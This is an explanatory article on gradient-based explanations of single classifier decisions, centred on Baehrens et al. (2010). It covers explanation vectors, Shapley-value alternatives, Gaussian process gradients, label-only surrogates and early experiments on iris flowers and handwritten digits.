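# Explaining a classifier's decision by its gradient: the method of Baehrens et al. (2010) and its extensions to other models

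## What does it mean to explain one decision of a classifier?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, molecules into harmful or harmless, and loan applications into accept or deny. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule may consist of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Gradient-based explanation accounts for a single decision of such a model by measuring how the output would change with a slight change in each part of the input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed it as a method for any classifier in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, and researchers have since extended it to deep neural networks, other kinds of learned model and graphs of arguments.

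The method produces a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its influence on one output of a model. A feature is one input variable, such as a pixel value or an applicant's income. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes this task from causal analysis and from explanation in the wider sense, which also includes rules, examples and counterfactual stories. In a causal analysis, an applicant whose income rises may also take on new expenses, but an attribution that varies only income leaves out the effect of those expenses.

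### Classifiers and their boundaries

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, define a classifier as a function that maps each possible input to a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each class. In a probabilistic classifier, the numbers add up to 1 and serve as class probabilities. A classifier that outputs only a label also fits this definition, with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class.

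With two classes, it is enough to know p(x), the probability that the input x belongs to the positive class. The usual rule is to choose the positive class when p(x) exceeds 0.5. The points where p(x) equals 0.5 form the decision boundary, which is a curve when there are two features and a surface when there are more.

A toy classifier takes two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes the probability of the positive class as p(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Its decision boundary is the curve x₁x₂ = 0.5, which cuts off the upper right corner of the square of possible inputs. A case at (0.9, 0.2) has probability 0.18, so the classifier puts it in the negative class. Why does the classifier make this decision?

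### Global and local questions

A local explanation concerns a classifier's decision on one case, whereas a global explanation names the features that matter to the classifier in general. Feature selection methods take the global approach, finding the inputs that a model needs to predict well over a whole data set. Baehrens and colleagues call this the ensemble view, though "global explanation" is the more common name today.

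A feature's importance across a whole data set can differ from its importance near one point, even in very simple data. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on points in a plane, where the positive class fills a right triangle and the negative class surrounds it. Feature selection gives the correct global result that both coordinates are equally important, since the triangle can't be defined with only one of them. Near a particular point, the importance of each coordinate depends on where the point lies. Both coordinates contribute along the hypotenuse and at the corners. Along each of the other two edges, the class depends almost completely on one coordinate. Next to a vertical edge, for example, a small step sideways crosses the boundary, while a small step up or down doesn't change the class.

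A global summary can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose increasing a feature's value raises the probability of the positive class for half the cases and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. The average effect is zero, although the feature affects the probability in every case.

Local explanation in this sense does not depend on whether the classifier is right. Baehrens and colleagues explain only the label that the model assigned, whereas feature selection judges inputs by how much they reduce the prediction error. Wrong decisions can therefore be explained just as correct ones can, and their explanations may be the ones a developer most wants to see.

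### Partial derivatives and the gradient

The partial derivative of a function with respect to one variable is the function's rate of change when only that variable changes. For the toy classifier p = x₁x₂, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and with respect to x₂ it is x₁. The gradient is the vector of all the partial derivatives, here (x₂, x₁).

At the case (0.9, 0.2) the gradient is (0.2, 0.9). Raising x₁ by 0.01 increases the probability from 0.18 to 0.182, while raising x₂ by the same amount increases it to 0.189, a gain 4.5 times as large, so x₂ is the more influential feature for this case. At (0.2, 0.9) x₁ is more influential, and over the whole square the two features are equally influential. The gradient also points in the direction in which a small step increases the probability fastest.

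These statements apply to small changes. If both features rise by 0.1, the gradient predicts a gain of 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11, but the actual gain is 0.12 because raising either feature increases the effect of the other. The derivatives also depend on the units. If a bank records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the partial derivative for income becomes a thousand times larger, although the model behaves the same. For this reason, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), whose *NeuralSens* software package computes such derivatives, advise users to normalize the input variables first.

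A neural network has no formula as short as x₁x₂, but it is a chain of simple steps. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed curve, its activation function. The chain rule gives the network's derivative as a product of the derivatives of these steps. Suppose an input feeds a unit through a weight of 2, the unit's curve has slope 0.25 at its current value, and the unit feeds the output through a weight of 3. That route contributes 2 × 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 to the partial derivative, and the full partial derivative is the sum over all routes from the input to the output.

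Backpropagation computes this sum efficiently by starting at the output and working backwards layer by layer, reusing the products it has already formed. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the amount of computation grows with the number of outputs when going backwards and with the number of inputs when going forwards. Going backwards is therefore much faster for a network with thousands of pixels as inputs and one class score as output. Engineers use backpropagation mainly in training, to find how the error depends on the network's weights, but the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) points out that the same backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the inputs. Anyone who already trains neural networks can therefore produce a gradient explanation with little extra work.

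### Transparent models and sensitivity analysis

Some classifiers need no extra method to explain a decision. A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds a threshold. Each result determines the next test, until the case reaches a leaf that gives its class. The path from the root to that leaf explains that one decision.

Naive Bayes, a probabilistic classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, also allows its predictions to be split up by feature. It multiplies one factor per feature, so taking logarithms turns the prediction into a sum with one term per feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The survival rate among all passengers was 32%, and the model gave her a 67% chance of surviving. Her sex accounted for the whole increase, while travelling third class lowered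 her chance and being an adult lowered it slightly.

Less transparent models needed other methods, many of them forms of sensitivity analysis, which means changing something and seeing how far the result moves. Statisticians applied it to data points, removing one observation at a time to find those with an outsized effect on an estimate. They also applied it to features. In a linear regression, a feature's coefficient is its effect everywhere, but in a non-linear model no single coefficient has that meaning. The usual substitute is the marginal effect, which Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, describe as either a derivative of the prediction function or the change in the prediction after a step of fixed size. They argue against averaging such effects into one figure for a whole non-linear model, a statistical version of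 the triangle problem.

The idea reached neural networks early. In April 1991 a programmers' magazine printed an article by the founder of a neural network company, Klimasauskas, in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, that explained a single credit decision. The network in the example gave an applicant 0.3, below the 0.5 needed for approval. Klimasauskas then listed what small changes to the application would do:

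| Change to the application | New output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Owning instead of renting | 0.31 | +0.01 |

On this reading, low income was the main reason for the denial. High expenses might be a secondary reason, and renting hardly mattered. The procedure approximates the gradient by nudging each input up and down and dividing the difference in output by the total change in the input. It needs two runs of the network for each feature, whereas backpropagation needs one backward pass for all of them. However, a rise in income has twice the effect of an equal fall. Since a derivative has only one value at a point, a step of 10% is already too large to approximate the derivative for this network.

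Klimasauskas warned that the numbers hold only for the current inputs, and that an input with no effect under a small change may still be important in combination with others. He also noticed that outputs respond most strongly near a boundary between classes and barely at all far from one, and suggested enlarging the change to the input until the output changes. Flat regions far from a boundary have remained a problem for gradient methods.

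A year later, *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions* (Hashem, 1992) gave exact expressions for a network's first and second derivatives with respect to its inputs. Most people who used such derivatives, however, wanted to understand the model as a whole rather than single decisions. In the partial derivatives method that Pizarroso and colleagues trace through the 1990s, the analyst computes the derivatives at every example in a data set and uses them to rank the input variables or remove irrelevant ones.

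Even the term "saliency map", which now usually means a picture of the attributions for one image, had a global sense at first. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on 64 brain scans from eight people to predict how fast they were moving their eyes. They defined the saliency of a point in the scan as how much the network's total training error changed when that point was removed. The map highlighted the visual cortex, as other analyses of the same data had done. But it was a single map for the whole network and did not explain why a given scan led to a given prediction.

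### Removing a feature

Mørch and colleagues removed features where others made small changes to them, and by 2008 removal had become a method for explaining single cases. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed comparing a model's prediction for a case with its prediction when one feature is unknown. The difference is the feature's contribution. To get the second prediction, the analyst can retrain the model without the feature, which is slow, or average the prediction over the values that the feature might have taken. The calculation uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for any classifier.

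Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008), in *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances*, extensively tested this procedure of removing one feature at a time and found several shortcomings. The clearest involves redundant features, which they later illustrated with a classifier that outputs 1 if at least one of two binary features is 1. When both features are 1, the output is still certain to be 1 after either one is hidden. The procedure therefore gives both features a contribution of zero and leaves the output unexplained.

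They fixed this by considering every subset of the features. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, minus the expected prediction when none are known. If all four combinations of the two features are equally likely, the expected prediction is 3/4 when neither feature is known and 1 when either is known to be 1. So v is 1/4 for each feature alone and 1/4 for both together.

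It remains to divide that 1/4 between the two features, and here Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned to game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had solved the problem of sharing the gains of a coalition in 1953. The Shapley value of a feature is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can become known. If the first feature comes first, it adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order the second adds 1/4 and the first adds nothing. The average is 1/8 each. For n features the formula is

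φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The argument for this division is a theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies all four of these conditions: the contributions add up to the total; two features that make the same difference to every set receive the same amount; a feature that never makes a difference receives zero; and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. Computing the Shapley value exactly takes a lot of computation because 30 features already have more than a billion subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

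Shapley values and gradients can have opposite signs, as in the toy classifier p = x₁x₂. Suppose that unknown features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With nothing known, the expected probability is 0.25. For the case (0.9, 0.2), it becomes 0.45 when only x₁ is known, 0.10 when only x₂ is known, and 0.18 when both are. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a Shapley value of +0.14 and x₂ a value of −0.21, which add up to 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07. But both entries of the gradient are positive. The low value of x₂ pulled this case below the average, and for a small step, increasing x₂ is the most effective way to raise the probability. Someone asking "why was I refused?" could want to know which features put them below the average or which changes would raise their probability.

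A Shapley value also depends on how unknown features are filled in. Sarpong and Commey distinguish drawing their values independently of the known features from drawing values that are likely given the known features. For example, suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always equal, with both at 1 in half of the cases and at 0 in the rest. For a case with both at 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Independent replacement credits all of this difference to x₁. The other choice gives each feature 1/4, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so a feature the model never uses receives half of the credit. The two choices are sure to agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

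### How new was the 2010 proposal?

In their related-work section, Baehrens and colleagues discuss several earlier methods for explaining individual decisions, although they wrote in their abstract that decision trees were the only existing method able to do so. The removal methods of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and of Štrumbelj and Kononenko both explain single cases. Lemaire and Féraud (2007) varied one input of a neural network at a time for a given case, and Suermondt (1992) proposed a measure of the loss from omitting one piece of evidence from a probabilistic expert system. Baehrens and colleagues also wrote that the neural network literature had taken only the global view, which overlooks the credit example of 1991.

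Baehrens and colleagues also claim narrower differences from these methods, and those claims are better supported. The gradient handles continuous features directly, whereas some of the earlier methods first had to discretize them. It also covers changes in any direction, including changes to several features at once, while the alternatives changed one feature at a time or left out whole sets of features. Derivatives of a model's output were familiar by 2010. Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the class probability as the explanation of a decision, called it an "explanation vector", and worked out how to obtain one even from a classifier that outputs only a label.

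## How does a gradient explain a prediction?

Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation vector separately for an ideal classifier that uses the true class probabilities, a trained model that outputs a probability, and a model that outputs only a label.

### The ideal classifier and the trained model

Suppose that cases and their classes come from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X stands for the features and Y for the class. The Bayes classifier g* gives each input the class that is least likely to be wrong:

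g*(x) = arg min over c of P(Y ≠ c | X = x).

No other classifier has a lower expected error rate. Nobody knows P(X, Y) in practice, so g* is a theoretical reference point. Definition 1 gives its explanation vector at a point x₀:

ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x), evaluated at x = x₀.

The vector measures how fast the combined probability of all other classes grows as x moves, with the assigned class held fixed. A positive entry means that increasing the corresponding feature makes the assigned class less likely. The journal version has g*(x) where the preprint by Baehrens and colleagues has g*(x₀). The two are equivalent away from a decision boundary, because all points close enough to x₀ have the same class. The definition assumes that the class probabilities are differentiable everywhere.

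Definition 2 covers a trained model with two classes and simply takes the gradient of p(x), its probability for the positive class:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀.

Suppose a model with two features, a and b, predicts the probability of the positive class as p = logistic(2a − b). The logistic function, logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule the gradient of p is p(1 − p) · (2, −1). At the case (1, 1), p is 0.731 and the gradient is (0.393, −0.197). A small increase in a therefore raises the probability, and an equal increase in b lowers it about half as much.

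The two definitions have different sign conventions. The vector from Definition 1 always points away from the assigned class, while the vector from Definition 2 always points towards the positive class. The model puts (1, 1) in the positive class, so Definition 1 gives the gradient of 1 − p, which is (−0.393, 0.197). At (0, 1), p is 0.269 and the class is negative, so Definition 1 gives the gradient of p, which is (0.393, −0.197). Definition 2 gives (0.393, −0.197) at both points.

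With more than two classes, there is no single positive class, so the assigned class is the natural reference. With two classes, a fixed reference lets an analyst compare cases, because a positive entry for a feature means the same thing in every case. Baehrens and colleagues rely on this when they plot the entries for thousands of molecules in one histogram. For a case in the positive class, they suggest reading −η to see which changes would favour the negative class.

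Definition 1 also merges all the rejected classes into one. If a longer petal lowers the probability of one rejected species and raises that of another by the same amount, the entry for petal length is zero.

### Probability or log-odds

At (3, 1) the example model gives p = 0.993, and the gradient is (0.0133, −0.0066). It points in the same direction as at (1, 1) but is about 30 times shorter, because the factor p(1 − p) has fallen from 0.197 to 0.0066. This is called saturation, where the output is so close to its limit that its gradient is almost zero.

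The short vector is correct for small steps. Raising a by 0.1 at (3, 1) adds only 0.0012 to the probability. It misleads anyone who extends it to a large step, such as the fall in a that would move the case into the negative class:

| Case (a, b) | p | Gradient of p | Fall in a needed | Fall in a estimated from the gradient of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.731 | (0.393, −0.197) | 0.5 | 0.59 |
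| (2, 1) | 0.953 | (0.090, −0.045) | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| (3, 1) | 0.993 | (0.0133, −0.0066) | 2.5 | 37 |

The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), do not saturate. For this model they equal 2a − b, so their gradient is (2, −1) everywhere. At (3, 1) the log-odds are 5, so a must fall by 5/2 = 2.5 to bring p to 0.5 if b stays fixed. This estimate is exact only because the log-odds are linear. However, their gradient is the same for a borderline case as for a very confident one, while the gradient of p is much larger for the borderline case, where a small change in the input affects p more.

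For any model with two classes, the two gradients at a point differ only by the factor p(1 − p), so both give the same ranking of features for a single case. The rankings can differ when an analyst averages the gradients over several cases. In an average of probability gradients, the case at (1, 1) has 30 times the weight of the case at (3, 1).

A neural network with several classes adds a complication. Its last layer computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, y_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_i). Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the two kinds of gradient are related:

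∂y_c/∂x = y_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ y_i ∂z_i/∂x).

The probability of class c rises only if its score z_c grows faster than the weighted average of all the scores, and the gradient of z_c alone leaves out this comparison. Lerma and Lucas show that adding the same function to every score can change the score gradients arbitrarily without changing any probability. The example model can be written with scores 2a − b for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. Adding 10b to both gives 2a + 9b and 10b. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of the positive score changes from (2, −1) to (2, 9), so b now seems to favour the positive class strongly.

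Lerma and Lucas therefore generally prefer probabilities, but accept scores for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Later papers also differ in which they use. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying from incomplete evidence of several kinds, uses the predicted class's score because the score's gradient does not pass through the softmax. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which adds up gradients along a path of inputs, did worse with scores than with probabilities in all nine combinations of data set and classifier. Saturation at the end of a path matters less because the path can start where the probability is still changing.

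The log-odds of the predicted class avoid both problems. They depend only on the probabilities, so adding the same function to every score doesn't change them. They also keep changing when the probability is close to 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proves this second point for language models in a related task, tracing a prediction back to training documents. As confidence approaches 1, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the scores shrinks to zero, while the gradient of the log-odds stays above a fixed bound. The proof covers only gradients with respect to the scores. If the scores barely respond to an input, the log-odds will barely respond either.

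### Deriving the gradient for a Gaussian process classifier

Baehrens and colleagues chose Gaussian process classification for their main example because it performed well in drug discovery, models the class probability directly, and has a gradient that can be written as a formula.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a classifier that uses a Gaussian process for a hidden function f, which can take any value. The probability of the positive class is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Before training, f has mean zero everywhere, so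 both classes are equally likely at every input.

Training changes the distribution of f to fit the labels. The new distribution is not normal and has no closed formula, so Baehrens and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution. They find this approximation by expectation propagation, which goes through the training cases repeatedly and matches means and variances for each. Kuss and Rasmussen compared this with Laplace's method, which centres the normal distribution on the peak of the true one. That peak lies too close to zero, so Laplace's method gives probabilities that are too close to one half.

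At a new input x, the hidden value now has a mean m(x) and a variance v(x). Averaging Φ over this uncertainty gives the predicted probability:

p = Φ(s), where s = m / √(1 + v).

The derivative of Φ is the normal density φ(s) = exp(−s²/2)/√(2π), so the chain rule gives ∇p = φ(s) ∇s. Both m and v change with x, and the quotient rule gives

∇s = ∇m / √(1 + v) − m ∇v / (2(1 + v)^(3/2)).

Substituting this produces the formula in the paper:

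∇p = [exp(−m²/(2(1 + v))) / √(2π)] · [∇m / √(1 + v) − m ∇v / (2(1 + v)^(3/2))].

The ∇m term is the effect of a change in the model's best guess, m, and the ∇v term is the effect of a change in its uncertainty, v. If v grows in some direction while m stays positive and constant, p falls towards 0.5 in that direction.

It remains to find ∇m and ∇v. The mean is a weighted sum of kernels, m(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with one weight for each training case. Baehrens and colleagues use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 when the two inputs coincide and fades to zero with distance. The derivative of the mean with respect to feature j is then

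∂m/∂xⱼ = −2w Σ αᵢ exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²)(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ).

The variance is v(x) = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k*, where k* is the vector of kernel values between x and the training cases, K is the matrix of kernel values between the training cases, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of variances from the approximation. For the RBF kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so its derivative is zero and ∂v/∂xⱼ = −2k*ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹ ∂k*/∂xⱼ.

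Far from the training data, this gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose there is one feature, the kernel is k = exp(−x²), and the only training case is a negative one at x = 0. Expectation propagation gives a mean of m = −0.564k and a variance of v = 1 − 0.318k². The probability of the positive class is 0.33 at x = 0, 0.42 at x = 0.83 and almost exactly 0.5 at x = 3. It rises with distance because the negative case's influence fades and the prediction returns to its starting value of 0.5. The gradient at x = 0.83 is therefore +0.138, pointing away from the data. Almost all of this comes from the mean returning to zero, and only 0.005 from the growing variance. Adding a positive case at x = −5 would hardly change these numbers, because the kernel is almost zero over that distance, so the gradient would point away from the only positive case.

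Baehrens and colleagues saw such vectors in a corner of their triangle example. They argue that these vectors do no harm in a search for the most influential features, because they were too short to see in the plot. In the one-case example, the gradient at x = 3 is indeed only 0.0001. But at x = 0.83 it is a third as long as the logistic model's gradient at (1, 1), so vectors at the edge of a cluster can be wrong and fairly long. One panel of the paper's figure draws every arrow at the same length, which hides such differences in length.

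The formula works only with Φ. Many Gaussian process classifiers instead use the logistic function, for which the average has no closed form. Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, approximates the average gradient for that case with a second-order Taylor expansion around the mean. He warns that the approximation can be inaccurate when the distribution of f is complex.

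Even an exact gradient explains only the model, including its mistakes. When Baehrens and colleagues fitted the triangle data with a linear kernel, the model missed the triangle, and the explanation vectors reproduced the mistake. A single mislabelled point also distorts the model nearby. This affects the gradient more than the prediction, because a small bump in the model's output can have steep sides. To reduce this effect, Baehrens and colleagues suggest averaging the gradients in a small window around the case being explained.

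### Classifiers that output only labels

A support vector machine (SVM) adds a constant to a weighted sum of kernels and assigns the class by the sign of the result. With an RBF kernel, the sum shrinks toward zero far from the data, so its slope on the far side of a cluster has the wrong sign for the same reason as in the Gaussian process. The SVM's output is also not a probability, and it is common to convert it to one with a fitted logistic curve (Platt, 1999). This changes the gradient's length but leaves it on the same line, so some vectors still point the wrong way.

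Baehrens and colleagues ignore the sum and work from the labels alone. They build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier g, and differentiate the surrogate. It is a Parzen window classifier, which places a bell-shaped Gaussian kernel k_σ of width σ on every training case. The surrogate's probability for class c is the share of the total kernel weight at x that comes from cases of that class:

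p̂(y = c | x) = Σ over cases with g(xᵢ) = c of k_σ(x − xᵢ) / Σ over all cases of k_σ(x − xᵢ).

The classes in this formula are the labels that g assigns, even where g is wrong. The width σ is the surrogate's only setting. Baehrens and colleagues choose the value for which the surrogate and g disagree on the fewest test cases. Definition 3 then takes the explanation vector from the surrogate:

ζ̂(z) = ∂/∂x p̂(y ≠ g(z) | x), evaluated at x = z.

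As in Definition 1, the vector points away from the assigned class. The classifier g assigns that class, so the vector has the correct sign even where the surrogate would assign a different label.

The paper writes out the derivative with several sums, which simplify to

ζ̂(z) = q(1 − q) · (c_other − c_same) / σ².

Here q is the surrogate's probability for the assigned class. The point c_same is the average position of the training cases in that class, weighted by their kernel values at z, and c_other is the same average for the remaining cases. The explanation vector runs from the nearby cases with the same label towards the nearby cases with other labels. This corrects the direction on the far side of a cluster, where the SVM's own slope gives the wrong one. The factor q(1 − q) also appears in the logistic model, and it again makes the vectors shrink when q is close to 0 or 1.

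The method can reproduce the logistic example exactly. Suppose a classifier outputs only the sign of 2a − b, and there are two training cases, a positive one at (1, −0.5) and a negative one at (−1, 0.5). With width σ = 1, the surrogate's probability for the positive class is logistic(2a − b), and the explanation at (1, 1) is (−0.393, 0.197). With σ = 2 the explanation is (−0.123, 0.062), and with σ = 0.5 it is (−0.141, 0.071). In this small example, the width changes the explanation's length but not its direction. Every width gives the same labels as the classifier, so minimising disagreement cannot determine which width to use.

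With more data, the width also affects the direction. Baehrens and colleagues tried three widths on an SVM trained on a ring-shaped pattern. The width that best fitted the SVM's labels, 0.00069, gave useful vectors along the class boundaries and zero vectors everywhere else. A width of 0.1 also gave vectors inside the classes, pointing to the other class. At a width of 1.0, only two directions were left, and some vectors pointed the wrong way. They recommend the middle width as more useful in practice, although it imitates the SVM less closely. An analyst who follows this advice needs some way other than fit to the labels to tell when the width is too large.

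The surrogate also has to imitate g in as many dimensions as there are features, which needs care, according to the paper. But g can label any number of new points, so the surrogate's training data are unlimited. Unlike the direct gradient, the surrogate method assumes that the data are stationary, meaning their distribution stays the same.

Newer methods still have difficulty when a model outputs labels without probabilities. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) estimates gradients from a model's outputs alone. It can use scores or confidences directly, but a bare label is not enough to compute the loss that the method differentiates.

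### Do equal labels mean equal explanations?

According to Baehrens and colleagues, the label-only method gives the same explanation for two classifiers that agree on all labels. This follows from the formula, which uses only g's labels. Agreement on the training cases, the test cases and the case being explained is enough.

By contrast, a classifier's labels place almost no limit on the direct gradient of Definition 2, as Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. Their theorem covers any binary classifier that assigns its label by the sign of a score. For any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that assigns the same label as the first at every point, and whose score has the gradient of the unrelated function everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision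 boundary.

The proof constructs the second classifier by shifting the unrelated function up in the positive regions and down in the negative ones until its sign matches the labels. These shifts are constant within each region, so they leave the gradient there unchanged. In the logistic example, with features between −5 and 5, the new score can be b + 10 where 2a − b is positive and b − 10 where it is negative, joined by a steep ramp at the boundary. The labels stay the same, but the gradient away from the ramp is (0, 1), which indicates that a has no influence and that b favours the positive class. In the original model, a had twice the influence of b, and b counted against the positive class.

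Trained networks can also differ in this way. Black and colleagues trained neural networks on the German Credit data set, varying only the random starting point or a single training case. Networks with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. The networks did not assign identical labels, so the result does not test the theorem directly.

Whether two models that always give the same answers should get the same explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know. The label-only method has an advantage for an applicant who receives only a yes or no, because the applicant has no use for other differences between the models. A developer who wants to know how a particular model computes its output needs the direct gradient, because the surrogate removes those differences.

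### Zero gradients and flat regions

Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the problem of a zero gradient with three clusters of points in a horizontal row. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the two outer clusters to the other. Only the horizontal position matters for the class. Yet the explanation vector is zero at the centre of the middle cluster, because the probability of the middle class is at its maximum there and the gradient at a maximum is zero.

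Their remedy starts from what the explanation vector is meant to find, namely the direction ε of a small step that most increases the probability of leaving the assigned class. A Taylor expansion splits this increase into a part that depends on the gradient and a part that depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives:

increase ≈ ∇P · ε + ½ εᵀHε.

When the gradient is zero, only the second-order term, which depends on the Hessian H, is left. Among steps of equal length, this term is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the function curves upwards most strongly.

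Suppose the probability of leaving the middle class is 1 − exp(−a²), where a is the horizontal position and the vertical position b has no effect. At a = 0 the gradient is (0, 0). The Hessian has the entry 2 for a and zeros elsewhere, so its leading eigenvector is (1, 0), which correctly identifies a as the relevant feature. A step of 0.1 to the right or left raises the probability by about 0.01. Since εᵀHε is the same for ε and −ε, the Hessian gives an axis but not a direction along it. That is correct at this point, because both directions lead to the other class.

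The Hessian helps less with saturation. In the logistic example, the Hessian of p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) times a matrix whose only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is (2, −1), the direction the gradient already gives. At (3, 1) the scalar factor is −0.0066, so the second derivatives are close to zero, like the first. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) proves a similar result for the training loss of neural networks. Under certain conditions on the class probabilities, all but one of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, and the remaining eigenvector is approximately parallel to the gradient. The Hessian also takes a lot of computation, since a model with 256 input pixels has 65,536 second derivatives for each output, about half of them duplicates.

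Derivatives don't help in a completely flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example that uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) is zero at and around (0, 0), so all its derivatives there are zero. This means only that a very small step from (0, 0) has no effect, because increasing either feature raises the output once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2.

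A nonzero gradient has the same limitation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient at one point carries no information about a function elsewhere if the function is known only to be differentiable. This holds even if the function is known to be a polynomial or to have a gradient below some fixed size, because the gradient can still change arbitrarily fast just beyond the point. The gradient becomes informative about the surroundings once there is a limit on how fast it can change. In the logistic example, it changes by at most 0.48 per unit of distance, so a prediction from the gradient for a step of 0.1 is off by at most 0.0024. For a step of that size in a from (1, 1), the actual error is 0.0019.

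For flat regions, Baehrens and colleagues suggest using the label-only method with a wider window, so that training cases across a boundary carry some weight in the estimate. This works only for points not too far from a boundary. For those deeper inside a class, they considered measuring the distance to the boundary or extending the removal method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, but left both to future work because they expected them to require a lot of computation.

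## What did the first experiments show?

Baehrens and colleagues tested explanation vectors on classifiers for iris flowers, handwritten digits and chemicals that may cause mutations. They explained the flower and digit classifiers through the Parzen window imitation, using only the labels those classifiers assigned. For the chemicals, they trained a Gaussian process classifier and used its own gradient.

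### Iris flowers

The iris data set, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, describes 150 flowers of three species by the length and width of their sepals and petals. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to tell *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*, which they merged into one class. They trained it on 100 randomly chosen flowers and tested it on the other 50.

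The classifier gives a new flower the most common label among its k nearest neighbours, the k training flowers with the most similar measurements. Cross-validation on the training flowers selected k = 4. The classifier mislabelled 3 of the 100 training flowers (3%) and 4 of the 50 test flowers (8%). The best imitation of the classifier had a kernel width of 0.26 and an error of 3%.

Petal length and petal width had the most influence, mainly in combination (their product is roughly the area of a petal), and the sepals mattered less. The vectors point towards larger petals for *setosa* flowers, whose petals are too small for *versicolor*, and towards smaller petals for *virginica* flowers, whose petals are too large. Because both species belong to the same class, "not *versicolor*", an average over the whole class would partly cancel these two effects.

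The iris data have only four features, so a reader can check these explanations against a plot of the measurements. This makes the experiment a useful test of the method, though it shows nothing new about irises. The data also resemble the three-cluster example, with *versicolor* between the two halves of the other class. The vector for a typical *versicolor* flower may therefore be close to zero, even though petal size decides its class.

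### Handwritten digits

The digit experiment used 16 by 16 pixel images from the US Postal Service, with each of the 256 pixels as a feature. Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 47 twos and 53 eights. It made no errors on these and mislabelled 5% of 100 test digits. The imitation of the support vector machine disagreed with it on 2% of the test digits.

An explanation vector for a digit has one entry per pixel, so it can be viewed as a small picture. To make it easier to interpret, Baehrens and colleagues moved each digit in equal steps along its vector and displayed the results. One image of a 2 turned into an 8 by gaining the strokes it lacked. Other 2s also had to lose some ink. One training image labeled "two" was a dash that had entered the data by mistake, and its vector still showed which pixels to add and remove to reach an 8.

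The method worked less well for eights. Their vectors mostly removed ink and added some in the lower part of the image, and some eights never became twos. Baehrens and colleagues suspect that these eights lay deep inside the cloud of eights. Keeping the original direction at every step, instead of computing a new vector, may also have contributed. On the test digits the vectors were less pronounced, and the vectors of several twos did not lead directly to eights. The paper shows selected digits and does not report how many changed class.

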